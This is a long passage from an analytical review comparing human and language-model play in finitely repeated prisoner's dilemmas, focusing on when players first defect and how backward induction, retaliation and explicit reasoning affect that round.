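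To see whether the thresholds moved, Embrey and colleagues looked only at pairs who had both cooperated in round 1. In these pairs, the first defection came earlier, on average, as players gained experience. After round 1, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten matches. This agrees with Selten and Stoecker, who also left out matches that never became cooperative. It also fits the 1993 data, in which cooperation in the last round soon fell, while cooperation in earlier rounds rose at first and then began to fall once players mostly defected in the following round.

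Not everyone lowers their threshold. Someone who starts with a low one may find that most partners would have waited longer, and decide to wait longer too. This is one reason unravelling is slow, and it makes the round of first defection hard to predict even in a group whose members all use threshold strategies.

An experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee gives some idea of how people decide when to defect. Teams of two agreed on each choice by sending each other messages. According to Embrey and colleagues, the teams defected earlier than individuals did and their cooperation unravelled faster. They tried to defect one round before they expected the other side to, without allowing for the possibility that the other side was thinking the same way. This is a single step of the backward-induction argument in each match, whereas defecting in round 1 of a ten-round match requires nine. Because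 talking the game over made the teams defect earlier, they are a useful human comparison for models that write out their reasoning.

### Whether the unravelling ever stops

After 30 matches, people in the milder eight-round game still cooperated in round 1 almost 90 per cent of the time. To see what more practice would do, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person's choices and simulated up to 1,000 matches. In the simulations, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent in the other three games. In the milder eight-round game it lasted through all 1,000 matches, mainly in the early rounds, but was still falling slowly. By the end, cooperation in that game was about 20 per cent in round 4 and 1 per cent in round 8.

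The payoffs accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers gave the harsher payoffs to the simulated players from the milder eight-round game, without changing their initial beliefs or how they learned, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 matches. Removing the most cooperative players from the simulation made cooperation fall only a little faster.

For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues recruited 113 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play 20 matches a day for 20 consecutive weekdays. Each match had ten rounds, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, which give a gain of 1 and a loss of 1. The 94 people who completed the experiment played an average of 375 matches and earned about $107 each.

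In the first week their play resembled that of the laboratory subjects. The few people who defected at the start of matches mostly stopped, while the rest began defecting earlier in the final rounds. After about the seventh day, the distribution of rounds in which people first defected no longer changed detectably from day to day. The overall cooperation rate stayed above 84 per cent throughout the experiment.

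The researchers attribute this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call "resilient cooperators". From day 7 onwards, each of them used grim trigger in at least 80 per cent of their matches, so in those matches they did not defect first, even in round 10. They earned less than the others on every day after the first. The other 58 players defected first in about round 8.2 on average over the same period. In an exit survey, 38 people said they had resisted defecting first throughout, and 33 of them were among the 36.

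The payoffs show how a large minority of such players can stop the unravelling. Suppose that 40 per cent of players never defect first and everyone else plans to defect in round 8. A player's average score per match then depends on when they plan to defect:

| Player's plan | 40% of partners never defect first | All partners plan to defect in round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in round 7 | 46.0 | 46 |
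| Defect in round 8 | 45.6 | 44 |
| Defect in round 10 | 46.0 | 42 |

If every partner plans to defect in round 8, a player who defects in round 7 earns 2 points more than one who defects in round 8 and 4 more than one who waits until round 10. With the resilient cooperators present, defecting in round 7 earns only 0.4 points more than defecting in round 8, and the same as waiting until round 10. A player who waits loses points to the partners who defect in round 8 but earns 52 from each resilient cooperator. People who respond to their scores therefore have little reason to keep defecting earlier.

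Mao and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. Cooperation stayed stable for 4,000 matches with 40 per cent resilient cooperators, but unravelled all the way to round 1 with fewer than about 10 per cent.

The share of resilient cooperators may differ from 40 per cent in other settings. Only 3 of Selten and Stoecker's 35 students refused on principle to defect first, in a game that rewarded defection more. The Mechanical Turk workers could also have guessed that they were meeting the same people repeatedly, which may have made cooperation seem worthwhile. Asked for their reasons, some resilient cooperators mentioned the other player's welfare or fairness, others thought cooperation would earn them more in the long run, and some gave no reason. A single session would not have identified them, because more than 40 per cent of players cooperated this way at first and some gave up after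 being exploited for days.

Overnight, people also seemed to lose some of what they had learned. Cooperation was higher in the first match of a day than in the last match of the day before, by about 17 percentage points in round 9 and about 14 in round 10. If a night's break has this effect on people, a language model with no record of its earlier matches should not be compared with people in the middle of a long session.

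### Numbers to compare a model with

The table gives the results for a group's first and last matches, which Embrey and colleagues calculated from the raw data. The usual payoffs in experiments on models, 5, 3, 1 and 0, have a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5. Friedman and Oprea studied four sets of payoffs, and the table includes the two closest to these.

| Experiment | Rounds | Gain, loss | Matches | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in the last round | Average first-defection round |
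|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrey and colleagues, harsher | 4 | 3, 2.83 | 30 | 48% → 15% | 14% → 0% | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| Embrey and colleagues, milder | 4 | 1, 1.42 | 30 | 45% → 45% | 18% → 0% | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| Embrey and colleagues, harsher | 8 | 3, 2.83 | 30 | 44% → 58% | 22% → 3% | 2.7 → 3.0 |
| Embrey and colleagues, milder | 8 | 1, 1.42 | 30 | 57% → 88% | 26% → 9% | 3.7 → 5.1 |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 1.33, 0.67 | 8 | 43% → 73% | 37% → 3% | 2.8 → 4.4 |
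| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 0.67, 0.67 | 8 | 50% → 87% | 30% → 23% | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 1.67, 1.33 | 20 | 36% → 86% | 14% → 0% | 1.5 → 5.5 |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 2.33, 2.33 | 20 | 61% → 93% | 22% → 7% | 3.2 → 7.4 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 0.44, 0.78 | 2 | 60% → 67% | 20% → 27% | 4.6 → 5.5 |

A model that sees nothing of its earlier matches is best compared with people in their first match, and a model whose prompt includes many earlier matches is best compared with people in their last. Friedman and Oprea's first-match figures are a less reliable measure of how people play without experience than the others, because each person played all of the study's games and so may already have practiced with different payoffs.

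In the first match of these eight-round and ten-round games, 39 to 64 per cent of people defected in round 1. After 20 matches of ten rounds, only 7 to 14 per cent did. A model that defects in round 1 is therefore behaving like many beginners, but it would look unusually quick to defect compared with experienced players.

These averages are a poor guide to when people plan to end established cooperation. The best comparisons for that come from the ten-round experiments with experienced players. Selten and Stoecker's students intended to defect in round 9.2 on average in their thirteenth match and in round 7.4 in their twenty-fifth. The players in Mao and colleagues' experiment who were willing to defect first did so in about round 8.2. A model that cooperates with its partner through round 8 and defects in round 9 or 10 is well within the human range. A model that ends mutual cooperation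 in round 5 does so earlier than most experienced people, but only slightly earlier than the earliest Bielefeld group, which averaged round 5.5.

The low last-round cooperation rates in the table also include people whose partners had already defected, and who therefore had no reason to cooperate. If two copies of a model reach round 10 without defecting, the fair comparison is with people who have also had nine rounds of mutual cooperation. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, about 40 per cent of players were usually willing to cooperate in round 10 under those conditions, even after weeks of practice.

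## When language-model agents defect in games of known length

Language models differ widely in when they defect. Some of OpenAI's smallest models and an older Google model defect in round 1, as many human beginners but few experienced people do. Several larger models defect against a cooperative partner only in the last round, a round or two later than most experienced people who are willing to defect first. Others, including several versions of Claude, mostly don't defect unless their partner does. The tests show few clear cases of models ending cooperation in round 7, 8 or 9, as many experienced people do.

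One small experiment directly shows when language-model agents defect in games of known length. The largest dataset combines different games and opponents, and its published averages don't distinguish a model that defects first from one that retaliates.

### Ten rounds between cooperative models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B play each other and copies of themselves, for a total of 15 pairings. In one version, the prompt stated that the match would last exactly ten rounds and included every earlier choice.

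GPT-5 first defected in round 10 of every match. The other four models never defected, which counts as a first-defection round of 11. Every model's partner cooperated through round 9, so GPT-5 was not retaliating. When the prompt said that the match would last at least ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated throughout, so it seems to have responded to the announced end.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, GPT-5 would earn 32 points against each of the other models, and they would earn 27. Pal and colleagues find it remarkable that the other four models did not defect in the last round, since doing so earns more points whatever the partner does. GPT-5 took only this first step of backward induction. If it had expected its own copy to defect in round 10, it could have earned more by also defecting in round 9.

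Experienced people who are willing to defect first typically do so between rounds 7 and 9. All five models waited longer. The four that never defected behaved like the "resilient cooperators" in Mao and colleagues' month-long experiment.

The experiment is narrow, however. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make each model's answers nearly the same every time, so the matches show little about how much a model's play varies. They also found that adding one sentence, which told the models to maximise their own points, made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switch to defecting almost always in matches described only as lasting "several rounds". This is a poor way to maximise points against a partner who would have cooperated. The three models may have taken the instruction as a cue to compete instead of working out what would earn the most.

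### Three patterns among 25 models

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which are about cooperation. The prompts stated the number of rounds. Nine of the cooperation games had ten rounds, and the other, about whether to visit a crowded bar, had twenty. Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed programs, with five matches for each combination. Nine larger models played only against the fixed programs, with one match for each combination.

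The table shows how often nine of the models cooperated in selected rounds. All except GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash played only against fixed programs.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
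| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes three types of endgame. "Terminal cooperators", such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, cooperate more than half the time in round 10. "Strategic exploiters", such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate more than half the time in round 9 but less than 10 per cent of the time in round 10. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time throughout. Several models fit none of these definitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about a third of the time in the last round, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate had already fallen to 30 per cent before the end.

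The models had no record of their earlier matches, so the closest human comparison is with people in their first match. In the three ten-round experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, between 36 and 61 per cent of people cooperated in round 1 of their first match, and between 14 and 22 per cent in round 10. The two Claude Opus models' cooperation rates were well above these ranges in both rounds.

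Gemini 3 Pro looks more like an experienced person in the first and last rounds, but not in between. It cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round 1 and never in round 10, almost the same as Andreoni and Miller's subjects in their twentieth match. Those subjects first defected in round 5.5 on average, and their cooperation broke down over several rounds. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated about as often in round 9 as in round 3, then stopped in round 10.

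GPT-5 Nano cooperated less in round 1 than any human group described earlier. The lowest rate among those groups was 15 per cent, for people who had played 30 four-round matches with harsh payoffs.

According to Affonso, the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, because their written explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round 10. Affonso acknowledges that the models may also not have been inclined to apply backward induction. The prompt listed the points for each outcome, but Affonso did not run the planned versions with stated goals at scale, so a model that cooperated in the last round was not necessarily failing at a task it had been given.

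### Nine games in one curve

The percentages in the table combine results from the nine cooperation games that lasted ten rounds, and only four of these are prisoner's dilemmas. Three are public goods games, in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. One of the other two is about a shared resource, and the other is about a restaurant bill that diners split equally.

The four prisoner's dilemmas also differ in ways that affect when agents defect. One uses the usual payoffs, and two others raise the payoff for defecting alone from 5 to 6 or 7. Taking turns exploiting each other gives players a higher average payoff than steady cooperation at 7 and the same average at 6, so an early defection in either game could be an attempt to start taking turns.

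The fourth version, which Affonso calls "mild", pays 4 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. Defecting on a cooperator gains only 1 point over mutual cooperation, but the cooperator loses 2 compared with mutual defection. By the formula given earlier, a player should cooperate in this game only if the chance that the partner is a conditional cooperator is above 20 per cent. That threshold is 6 or 7 per cent in the other three versions, so by this measure the mild version is the least favourable to cooperation.

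Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of its last rounds, so it must have defected in the last round of every prisoner's dilemma match in the sample. The four large Claude models must likewise have cooperated in every first round. Intermediate figures are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6's 57 per cent cooperation rate in round 10 could combine a much higher rate in the prisoner's dilemmas with a lower one in the other games, or the reverse.

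Affonso reports seven matches for the larger models in the endgame analysis, but this must be a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 56.9 per cent equals 41 matches out of 72, and no whole number out of seven gives that percentage. The paper's list of sample sizes also has 72 for this model and between 56 and 90 for the others in its group. Even with 72 matches, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

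### Breaking cooperation or retaliating

Many of the fixed programs defect first, which is a more serious difficulty. When a model defects in round 3 because its partner defected in round 2, the cooperation curve falls just as it would if the model had defected against a cooperative partner.

Affonso also measured how the models responded to their partner's last choice:

| Model | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected |
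|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.6's defections could have been retaliation. It defected 205 times in rounds 2 to 10, and in 171 of these cases its partner had defected in the round before. The other 34 defections followed a partner's cooperation, though some may have been delayed punishment for an earlier defection. The model never defected in round 1, so it was the first to defect in at most 34 of its 72 matches.

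GPT-5 Nano defected in nearly 98 per cent of first rounds, before its partner had done anything, so its early defection was not retaliation. It also almost never rewarded a partner who cooperated.

Gemini 3 Pro falls between the two. It defected 259 times after round 1, and 83 of those defections followed a partner's cooperation. Many of the 83 probably came in round 10, when it defected in all 61 matches. It also defected in the first round of 8 of the 61 matches.

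A calculation shows how misleading the combined curve can be. Suppose a player using grim trigger, which never defects first, even in round 10, plays one ten-round prisoner's dilemma against each of the 13 programs that Affonso lists. Three of the programs always defect in round 1, and one chooses at random. Another does the opposite of its partner's last move, so it defects right after its partner cooperates. The other eight never defect first, assuming that those that copy their partner start by cooperating.

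This player cooperates in every first round, in about 73 per cent of second rounds and in about 62 per cent of rounds after that. It first defects in round 7.7 on average, close to the figure for experienced people who plan to end cooperation near the end of a match, even though it never plans to defect. Claude Opus 4.6's curve looks much like this player's, starting at 100 per cent, dropping to 71 per cent in round 2 and ending at 57 per cent, but it also includes games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

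The human figures of 14 to 22 per cent in round 10 contain the same kind of mixture. A fairer comparison is with the roughly 40 per cent of Mao and colleagues' players who were usually willing to cooperate in round 10 if nobody had defected. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is unknown, but it must have cooperated in round 10 at least 52 per cent of the time when its partner had cooperated in round 9, even if all eight of its forgiving choices came in round 10. It therefore probably cooperates more than people at the end, but the gap may be smaller or larger than a comparison of 57 with 10 or 20 per cent suggests.

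The most direct evidence comes from matches against the program that always cooperates. Affonso reports that the large Claude models cooperated 100 per cent of the time in these matches in the standard prisoner's dilemma, including in round 10, the last round. The models had no defections to retaliate against, and they passed up the gain from defecting at the end. However, each model played only one such match.

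### What the published choices could settle

The cooperation curves alone put only loose limits on when a model first defects. For example, the share of matches in which the model has not defected by the end of round 5 cannot exceed its lowest cooperation rate in the first five rounds, because it must have cooperated in all of them. Adding up the corresponding limits for all ten rounds, and then adding one, gives the latest possible average first-defection round. The average is earliest if the defections are spread over as many different matches as possible.

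The average could be from 3.4 to 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 2.5 to 6.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 1.0 to 1.1 for GPT-5 Nano. All these ranges include retaliation. GPT-5 Nano clearly defects earlier than experienced people, but the other two ranges are too wide to show whether Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro do too.

Affonso has published every choice from every round, so anyone could replace these ranges with exact figures. They would keep only the prisoner's dilemmas, preferably the standard and mild versions, in which players score lower by taking turns defecting than by both cooperating. They would then record the round in which the model first defected and whether its partner had defected before then.

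Matches in which the partner defected first need separate treatment, because they don't show how long the model would have waited. Selten and Stoecker had their students' written reasons to help with this problem. For the models, a simpler method would be to calculate how often the model defects in each round, counting only matches with no earlier defections. The same calculation on the human data would give a fair comparison.

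The larger models would have few matches left. Each played every program once per game, so each has at most eight matches against programs that never defect first in the game with the usual payoffs, and at most 32 across all four prisoner's dilemmas. A model that defects first in almost a third of matches could still go eight matches without defecting. There is more data on the smaller models, including five matches per game in which each played a copy of itself.

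### Earlier tests and smaller models

The difference between defecting first and retaliating came up in one of the first long experiments. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play matches with an announced length of 100 rounds and the usual payoffs. Their opponents were programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, ranging from 0 to 1, and each model played 100 matches at each probability.

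Fontana and colleagues scored a player as "nice" in a match if it wasn't the first to defect, a measure that goes back to Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of around 1980. They concluded that all three models rarely defected first. But a model can easily score as nice against most of these opponents. A program that cooperates half the time, for example, will defect in round 1 in half of its matches, so the model has little chance to defect first.

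The program that always cooperated was a much harder test. Against it, the models got through the whole match without defecting in about half of the runs. In the other half, they defected without provocation. The niceness score separates defecting first from retaliating, but it doesn't record the round, so these defections could have come in round 2 or round 100. Measuring the round of first defection would show the timing, but that measure also includes retaliation.

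Fontana and colleagues judged the models at least as cooperative as people, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than people. They based this on published studies of human strategies, mostly in matches where chance decided after each round whether play continued. Their judgment is therefore weak evidence about how the models compare with people who know which round is the last.

More recent work with small models has a closer human comparison but a less suitable prompt. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five models that can run on a researcher's own computer. They used data from an experiment by Eladio Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which 92 people each played 100 rounds with a fixed partner. Players who defected while their partner cooperated earned 4 points instead of the usual 5, which made defection less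 tempting.

The people cooperated 56 per cent of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, Gemma 7B cooperated 93 per cent of the time, and Falcon 7B cooperated at a similar rate to Gemma. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more than people for most of the match but ended near the human rate. Only Phi Mini, at 28 per cent, cooperated less than people.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of a known last round, because the prompt specified only "many rounds". It also described the models as human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which might have discouraged them from planning. Apart from Qwen, which never defected, the averages don't show which models defected early. Gemma defected in about seven rounds out of a hundred, but the first of these could have come at any point. Gao and Raffo suggest repeating each test in independent runs, since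 a single long match can depend heavily on one early choice.

A larger open model also failed to respond to the end of the game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that chose how many tokens to contribute in each round. Even when the prompt pointed out the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. People usually contribute less at the end but still give something, while a points-maximiser would contribute nothing. The paper suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those it tested. This fits GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not the large Claude models, unless they could work out the gain from defecting and chose not to take it.

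Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report what they call "end-game alignment toward defection" in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The models were playing a public goods game with three players and ten announced rounds, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each player could keep 10 points or put them into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally. A player always ended up with fewer points by contributing than by keeping them, though at the highest multiplier the difference was only a third of a point.

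The endgame analysis measures how often the three players made different choices. By the later rounds they mostly made the same choice, and Huynh and colleagues use the separate contribution rates to show that this choice was usually to keep the points. But contributions started at about 40 to 60 per cent and fell over the whole match. When the prompts were in Vietnamese, much of the drop came in the first few rounds. The decline looks more like a gradual loss of cooperation than a reaction to the last round. The prompts had also told some players to be selfish, and those players stopped contributing almost immediately.

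The same researchers also ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and found no comparable collapse at the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to become more cooperative as the match went on, while Mistral Large defected most noticeably in round 2. These results are hard to interpret because the paper describes the numbers in its payoff table as gains in one place and as penalties in another, and this reverses which option counts as defection. Huynh and colleagues had no human data from matching conditions, so their experiment cannot show whether the models defected earlier than people.

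### Differences between developers and generations

Overall cooperation in Affonso's ten games ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The four large Claude models were within three percentage points of each other. Cooperation rose in newer Google models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. It fell in newer small OpenAI models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini.

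The trends are less consistent once the larger models are included. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, close to GPT-4o Mini's rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36 per cent of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56 per cent. So a developer's newest model does not necessarily follow the trend of its earlier ones. It is unclear whether alignment training explains the differences, because models from different companies also differ in many other ways.

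Some of the differences also come from the opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But Haiku played against other models as well as programs, and its partners had cooperated in half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. If Haiku had met partners as cooperative as Opus's and responded to them as it did to its own, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of rounds after the first, compared with its actual 37 per cent and Opus's 68 per cent. Partners could account for somewhat less than half of the gap, though they also cooperate more when the model does.

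A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches but only 20 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. There it cooperated more often after its partner defected (22 per cent) than after its partner cooperated (14 per cent), which makes no sense as a strategy.

The labels are one possible reason. Pal and colleagues used L for cooperation and R for defection throughout. In Affonso's description, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. A model that lost track of the letters, or repeated the one it saw most often in the history, could then appear to reward defection. The two studies also used different opponents, and Affonso allowed more randomness in the models' answers, so the labels may not be the whole explanation.

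GPT-5 waited until round 10 to defect in Pal and colleagues' experiment, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano mostly defected throughout Affonso's. No single experiment compared all three, so the difference could come from model size or from how the experiments were run.

A later experiment with models of about the same generation as Affonso's newest also found different endings. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, with instructions adapted from an earlier experiment on people. The partners followed either a generous or an exploitative strategy, had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and showed a facial expression after each round.

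The older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, played the last round much as they had played the earlier ones. The newer models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection in the last round. This agrees with the split Affonso found in a longer match with different partners. De Melo and colleagues call the newer models "reasoning" and the older ones "non-reasoning", but they note that the two groups also differ in size, training data and safety training.

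## How explicit reasoning changes the round of defection

Reasoning at length does not by itself make a language model defect earlier. Some small reasoning models defect early because they compare only the payoffs of a single round. Several larger models mostly cooperate in repeated games whether or not they reason before choosing. Models that reason about the end of a match tend to defect in the last round, while most experienced people who are willing to defect first do so earlier.

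Only one of the experiments, on small open models, measured the round in which a model first defected. The others report cooperation rates, points or the models' written reasoning. These can suggest why a model defected, but they are weaker evidence of when it did.

### Three reasons for defecting

A model can defect because it compares only what each choice would earn in the current round, where defecting always earns more. This comparison does not depend on the round number, so the model should defect from round 1 onwards, even in a match with no known end.

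A model that takes only the first step of backward induction defects in round 10 of a ten-round match and in round 20 of a twenty-round match. Each further step moves the first defection one round earlier, as far as round 1.

A model may also defect because it predicts that its partner might, which would leave it cooperating alone. It may defect in round 1 if it makes that prediction from the start, or later if something in the partner's play leads to it.

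The table shows when each kind of model would first defect in a ten-round match if its partner in fact uses grim trigger.

| Reason for defecting | Model knows the last round | Model doesn't know the last round | Model knows the last round and the partner's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round calculation | Round 1 | Round 1 | Round 1 |
| Backward induction, first step only | Round 10 | No defection for this reason | Round 10 |
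| Complete backward induction | Round 1 | No defection for this reason | Round 10 |
| Distrust | Round 1, or when suspicion arises | Round 1, or when suspicion arises | No defection for this reason |

A defection in round 1 of an ordinary match of known length therefore fits three of the four rows. Varying the announced length or telling the model how its partner will play can help distinguish those three.

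The model's written reasoning is also evidence, but asking for it may change what the model chooses. De Melo and colleagues therefore kept the runs in which they asked for explanations separate from their main runs.

### A calculation that leaves out later rounds

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1) and two are instruction-tuned (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B). In the prompt for repeated matches, they gave the usual payoffs and the exact number of rounds, and told the model to maximise its total score. The instruction-tuned models also had to give a reason in under 100 words, so all five models produced some written reasoning.

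In one experiment, the models played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each of four programs. The programs choose their moves partly at random, with probabilities that depend on both players' last moves. The two "extortionate" programs defect in round 1 and after every defection by the model, and only sometimes cooperate after the model cooperates. The two "generous" programs cooperate in round 1 and whenever the model has just cooperated, and sometimes cooperate after it defects.

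Qwen3 8B explained a defection in round 3 with a short calculation. If *p* is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Defecting earns more whatever *p* is, so the model defected. In a decision in round 14, it estimated from the history that *p* was about one half, calculated that defecting would earn about 3 points on average and cooperating about 1.5, and defected again.

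The calculation is correct for one round, but it treats *p* as fixed. In these matches, *p* depends on what the model did in the round before. Suppose the model has been cooperating with the more generous program. Defecting gains it 2 points but lowers the program's chance of cooperating in the next round from 100 to 18 per cent. Even if the model cooperates again immediately, it loses about 2.5 points in that next round, so it ends up about half a point worse off.

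The published probabilities also show what a player would earn per round, in the long run, by always making the same choice:

| Program | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Mildly extortionate | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Mildly generous | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Strongly generous | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Steady cooperation earns more against all four. A player who knew the program's probabilities would do best, on average, by cooperating for 29 rounds and defecting in round 30. The player could find this strategy by backward induction, starting at the end and asking how a choice in round 29 affects round 30, and so on back through the game. Qwen3's calculation is not backward induction because it uses neither the number of rounds nor the effect of one round on the next.

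Jung and colleagues measured how much more the models cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. They also measured how far cooperation fell when the partner had just exploited the model, compared with rounds that followed mutual cooperation. Both columns are in percentage points:

| Model | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Fall in cooperation after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
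| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12 | −28 |

The researchers conclude that instruction-tuned models are passive and easy to exploit, while reasoning models pursue short-term gains. The division is less clear for individual models, since Olmo reacted to its partner even less than Gemma did. Passivity was also a reasonable way to earn points. Against the extortionate programs, the reasoning models' matches ended up close to mutual defection, which earns 1 point a round, while steady cooperation would have earned them about 2 or more. But steady cooperation would also have given the strongly extortionate program 3.7 points a round, and a player who cares about fairness might reasonably refuse.

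Reasoning models don't always follow the one-round calculation either. Jung and colleagues also ran single-round games, where that calculation is a complete argument for defecting. When the models had no information about their partner, the reasoning models still cooperated 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the instruction-tuned models. Only ten of the trials were of this kind, so these percentages are rough.

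In another thousand trials, the prompt gave the partner's reputation. The reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-reputation partners than with low-reputation ones, compared with 37 points for the instruction-tuned models. Being told that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the instruction-tuned models. Neither piece of information would have affected a model that only compared 3*p* with 4*p* + 1.

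### First defection in societies of five

For the ten-round matches, Jung and colleagues put five copies of one model into a "society". Each copy played one match against every other copy, and then the cycle repeated. The agents saw the history of their current match and anonymous records of their earlier ones, but couldn't tell which past partner they were facing.

In some societies, two of the five agents had instructions to act as "resilient cooperators", a role modelled on the players in Mao and colleagues' month-long experiment. The other three had no special instructions. The researchers compared the round in which these three first defected with the round in which agents first defected in societies without resilient cooperators.

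| Model | Change in first-defection round | Change in cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.3 rounds later | +14 points |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.5 rounds later | +12 points |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | No clear change | +1 point |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No change | −12 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 rounds earlier | −9 points |

On average, the reasoning models first defected about 0.6 rounds later when the cooperators were added, while the instruction-tuned models first defected about 1.4 rounds earlier. The shift in the instruction-tuned average comes entirely from Gemma. Llama cooperated less but didn't start defecting any earlier, so its extra defections must have come after its first.

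Qwen3 could have defected later without any change in how it reasons. Each agent without special instructions had four partners, two of which were now cooperators. If the agent mostly defected in response to a partner's defection, meeting fewer defectors would delay its own first defection. If the whole delay came from matches with the cooperators, Qwen3 defected about 2.7 rounds later in those matches.

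Gemma's result is harder to explain, but the cooperators may have been too forgiving. Mao and colleagues' cooperators mostly used grim trigger, which never forgives, whereas the prompt for these agents recommended a brief punishment followed by a return to cooperation. Suppose that such an agent defects for one round after a defection, then cooperates again whatever happens. A partner who defects in every round would alternately earn 5 and 1, or 30 points over ten rounds. Steady mutual cooperation also earns 30, while constant defection against grim trigger earns only 14. Early defection would therefore lose a player far fewer points than it did in the human experiment.

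The agents told to cooperate also followed that instruction poorly. Gemma's cooperators first defected about 6.5 rounds earlier in the mixed society than in one made up entirely of cooperators. Since the round of first defection is capped at 11, they must have first defected by about round 4.5 on average in the mixed society, despite instructions to stay patient. Some of these defections were probably the mild retaliation that the prompt allowed.

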